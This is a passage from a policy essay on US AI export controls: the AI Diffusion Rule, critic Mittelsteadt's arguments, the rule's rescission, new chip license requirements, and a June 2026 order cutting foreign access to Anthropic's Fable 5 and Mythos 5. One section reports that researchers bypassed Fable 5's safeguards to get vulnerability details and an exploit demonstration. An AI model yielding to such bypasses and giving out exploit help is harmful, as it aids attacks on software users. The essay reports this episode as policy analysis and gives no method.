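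Mittelsteadt predicted that unequal access would cause resentment. The European Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced the rule. Its technology and trade commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk" (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Biden's AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon*).

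On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Heim played down the rule's practical effect because most countries had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips. Egan objected that the US government was publicly telling other governments that it would decide their place in AI, something countries usually do in private, and she thought the offense this caused was a real drawback. At least one of the rule's supporters thus conceded the point about resentment, though it is harder to say whether resentment would have changed what countries bought.

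Harithas warned that some Tier 2 countries would gradually pool resources, design simpler chips for particular industries and build on open models, though he did not expect a rush to China. In his view, they would depend on the United States only as long as complying with the rule was less burdensome than switching and the alternatives remained poor. He compared the rule to the US sanctions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which he credited with starting China's drive for self-sufficiency in 2019.

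A quick switch to Chinese chips was unlikely. Harithas cited a count by Epoch AI in which only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Huawei's chips. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Meyer that Huawei could not even meet demand at home. Switching models is easier, because a company in Warsaw can download an open Chinese model for free and run it on the chips it already has. Mittelsteadt's worry about foreign models was therefore more realistic in the short run than the chip industry's worry about foreign chips.

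Pressure from the rule may also have made some governments more cooperative. Singapore arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China, and CSIS suggests that Singapore's concern about its Tier 2 status may have contributed to the crackdown. This is a guess about the government's motives, but it fits the supporters' view that the tiers gave Washington leverage.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who believes that can accept a slow loss of goodwill, as Harithas acknowledged. In his argument about revenue and research, Mittelsteadt assumes a longer competition, in which customers lost in 2025 still matter years later. Measuring how much drift the rule caused would have required several years of data on purchases in Tier 2 countries,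 but the government withdrew the rule before the caps took effect.

Several people who favored tiers still thought BIS had drawn them badly. Heim found Tier 1 too rigid and wanted clear conditions for joining it. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2025 for keeping a version of the tiers while treating India, Israel and Poland better, and Harithas proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A" with larger chip allocations. Of these changes, only admission to Tier 1 would have met Mittelsteadt's main concern, because a larger chip allocation would not have made model weights easier to get.

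## The 2025 rescission, Mittelsteadt's reaction and later controls

In May 2025, shortly before exporters had to comply, news outlets reported that the Trump administration planned to rescind the rule rather than repair its tiers. In a statement that Cooper quotes, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

In a Cato Institute statement responding to the reports, Mittelsteadt similarly called the rule an "immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and welcomed what he understood to be a partial repeal. He asked whether Trump would "also reverse the planned export controls on advanced AI models." He warned that if those controls stayed, licenses and security costs could still hold back American AI abroad.

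### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The Commerce Department announced the rescission two days before the compliance date. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement at some later date. That day it also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and how companies could guard against smuggling.

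This answered Mittelsteadt's question only by implication. The announcement never mentions model weights, but Kessler's instruction covered the whole rule, so a developer could now send a controlled model to a Polish host without a license and expect no enforcement action from BIS. The license requirement for weights would have been the first US export control of its kind, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nobody outside the government knew whether the replacement would restore it.

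Mittelsteadt had reason to expect only a partial repeal. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda stated that BIS intended to "rescind portions" of what the rule had added.

Mittelsteadt returned to the subject of foreign markets in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. In another statement for the Cato Institute, he praised the plan's emphasis on AI diplomacy because "America's AI success depends on foreign market access." He thought the plan's biggest error was using government purchasing to influence the ideological slant of AI models. Customers abroad, he wrote, would not want models shaped by a foreign government's whims. His earlier comment to BIS had instead warned that Washington would make American models hard to obtain.

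### Still law until November 2026

A press release cannot repeal a federal regulation. The agency has to publish another regulation, and BIS took 18 months to do so.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional auditor, whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. The Commerce Department replied that it had only started the rescission process. Commerce had described this inconsistently, writing that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but had "initiated" one in a PDF dated one day earlier.

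GAO published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on 12 May 2026. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was too unfinished to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it suspended every exporter's obligations at once, and that Commerce should have submitted the order to Congress. In the meantime, the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

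BIS had already sent a draft of a new regulation to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but the review office announced on 13 March that the draft had been withdrawn. 3DTested, a website relaying a Reuters report, described it as a controversial chip rule that would have required investments from foreign companies. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never got past an early stage.

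Companies therefore had to decide how seriously to take a law that the government had told them to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and model weights to keep checking their deals against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A case was unlikely, because companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement. Mittelsteadt had warned that a license for weights would leave companies guessing about the next version of the rule. They did have to guess for a year and a half, but because of the way the administration dropped the license, which he had wanted it to drop.

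BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in another interim final rule. The new rule removes the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed (2026) adds in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that it also abolishes the national chip caps, validated status for data centers and the small-order exception. BIS kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

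The rescission took effect immediately, although BIS will accept comments on the new regulation until 19 January 2027. BIS removed the tiers and deleted the general license for model weights without replacing it. The answer to Mittelsteadt's question of May 2025 was therefore yes, in practice within days and in law after 18 months.

### Chip exports after the rescission

The same regulation that ended the worldwide caps added new limits on chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all former Tier 2 countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion. BIS also restored its pre-2025 license requirements for China, the Gulf states and other countries.

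The new requirement for the five countries exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales. An American data-center operator in Kuala Lumpur can therefore get chips without a license, while a Malaysian or British competitor cannot. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a British company could have applied for the same universal status as an American one, so in these five countries the Trump administration now favors American companies over close allies more openly than Biden's rule did. Mittelsteadt's complaint about unequal access still applies there, although Poland, his main example, no longer faces a cap.

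BIS also regulated rented chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Heim had admitted that the AI Diffusion Rule barely addressed this.

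The unfinished repeal may also have created a gap for Chinese buyers. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its October 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied to advanced chips. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that for about 18 months Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without a license, and that Trump officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. According to Morrison Foerster, the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure about the parts that restated older policy.

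The administration loosened its policy on sales to China itself. After the reversal on the H20, it approved limited exports of the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in their Lawfare essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Beijing, wanting to create demand for Chinese semiconductors, then discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying the H200, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them.

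The H200 complicates Mittelsteadt's argument about lost sales and research, because US restrictions were no longer the only obstacle once the Chinese government was also discouraging purchases. Years of US controls probably strengthened the Chinese government's desire for its own chips, but lifting one of them did not bring the customers back. Nvidia has not run short of money for research either. Gayed puts its revenue for fiscal 2026 at about $216 billion.

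None of this shows whether his argument was right about Brazil or Poland. BIS never enforced the caps on Tier 2 countries, so Nvidia cannot have lost any sales to licenses refused under them. The November 2026 license for five of those countries could eventually provide some evidence, but it has been in force for less than three weeks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to American AI models in a way that neither Mittelsteadt nor the rule's supporters had discussed.

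On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

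Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

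There is a reasonable case for acting on such a report. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile group a real advantage in attacking banks or infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Anthropic replied that this bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in these findings because it wanted its product back on sale, but it also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

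Even if the bypass was serious, nationality was an odd basis for the order. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works equally well for an American criminal. The order also affected people who were building American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading US labs at up to 70 percent.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune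 (2026) reported.

### Discretion without the tiers

The June order supports Mittelsteadt's general warning about official discretion. A company lost two products within hours because of a letter that did not explain the problem, and it got them back by negotiating. The order also departed from BIS's traditional view, which the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes, that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export.

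Mittelsteadt, though, expected constant revision to turn a license for model weights into something broader. Nothing public suggests that this happened. BIS had announced 13 months before the order that it would not enforce the license, and the order restricted API access, which the license had not restricted.

If anything, the episode also helps the rule's defenders, because Egan and Heim had preferred published conditions to the kind of private negotiation Anthropic got. Anthropic itself wanted a legal process for blocking unsafe models that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and did not ask the government to stay out.

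The order is not evidence about the tier system. It came from a different administration and was addressed to a single company, although Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the government extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It did not distinguish between allies and other countries. Banks in London and Warsaw both lost access, as did a bank in Chicago once Anthropic had switched the models off. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted only the weights, all three could have kept using the model over the internet.

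That difference matters for his argument about allied security. A Polish API user could have worked under the rule with little trouble, but had no way to avoid the June order.

### Foreign reactions

Mittelsteadt had predicted that unequal treatment would push other countries toward foreign models, and the reaction to the June order looked much like that. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that Henna Virkkunen, who had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on behalf of the European Commission, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its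 model as free of export-control risk.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three releases as responses to the order. The order may have shaped the advertising, but it did not prompt the projects, which must have been well under way before 12 June because competitive models take time to train. The same caution applies to Kerry's count of 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, many of which must predate the cutoff.

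Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. European distrust of US technology companies lasted for years afterwards, and the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. But by Kerry's own account Europe is still trying to reduce its dependence on American companies, which suggests that governments can resent a supplier for a long time without managing to replace it.

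Foreigners also resented something different this time. Mittelsteadt's prediction was about a ranking of countries and a license for model weights, whereas in June 2026 they learned that Washington could turn off a service they were already using. His July 2025 remark about customers who distrust a foreign government's whims is closer to this than his comment on the rule.

### Chinese models abroad

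Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Software developers can use OpenRouter to send requests to many different AI models. It measures traffic in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes in and produces.

The growth is large, but the two numbers may not be shares of the same total. If the top models carried half of all traffic, 61 percent of their usage would be only about 30 percent of all traffic, plus whatever smaller Chinese models added. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they are developers who want to compare and switch models. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in the figures. Counting tokens also favors cheap models, since developers can afford to run far more text through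 them. And the figures include American developers, so they cannot show how much foreign customers have switched.

Whatever the exact share, Mittelsteadt's license cannot explain the growth. BIS never enforced the control, so American developers were free in practice to send their weights to nearly any friendly country while Chinese models gained ground. The June order came too late to explain much of the growth, because the essay with these figures appeared on 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser blame chip controls, which they think forced Chinese companies to develop cheaper models and give them away. That may be part of the explanation, but low prices and freely available weights would attract developers whatever led Chinese companies to offer them.

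The figures do support one of his assumptions, that customers had good alternatives to American models and would use them. On OpenRouter, many did so within about two years. If a license requirement had made American models more expensive or harder to get, they would have faced stronger competition in 2026 than when BIS wrote the rule.

Governments have made similar choices. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, as does K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were in Tier 2, but the AI Diffusion Rule had never restricted the open American models they could have used instead. A government that wants to adapt a model and run it independently needs the weights, and leading American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private for their own reasons. Repealing the license did not change that, so the two countries are weaker examples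 for Mittelsteadt than they first appear.
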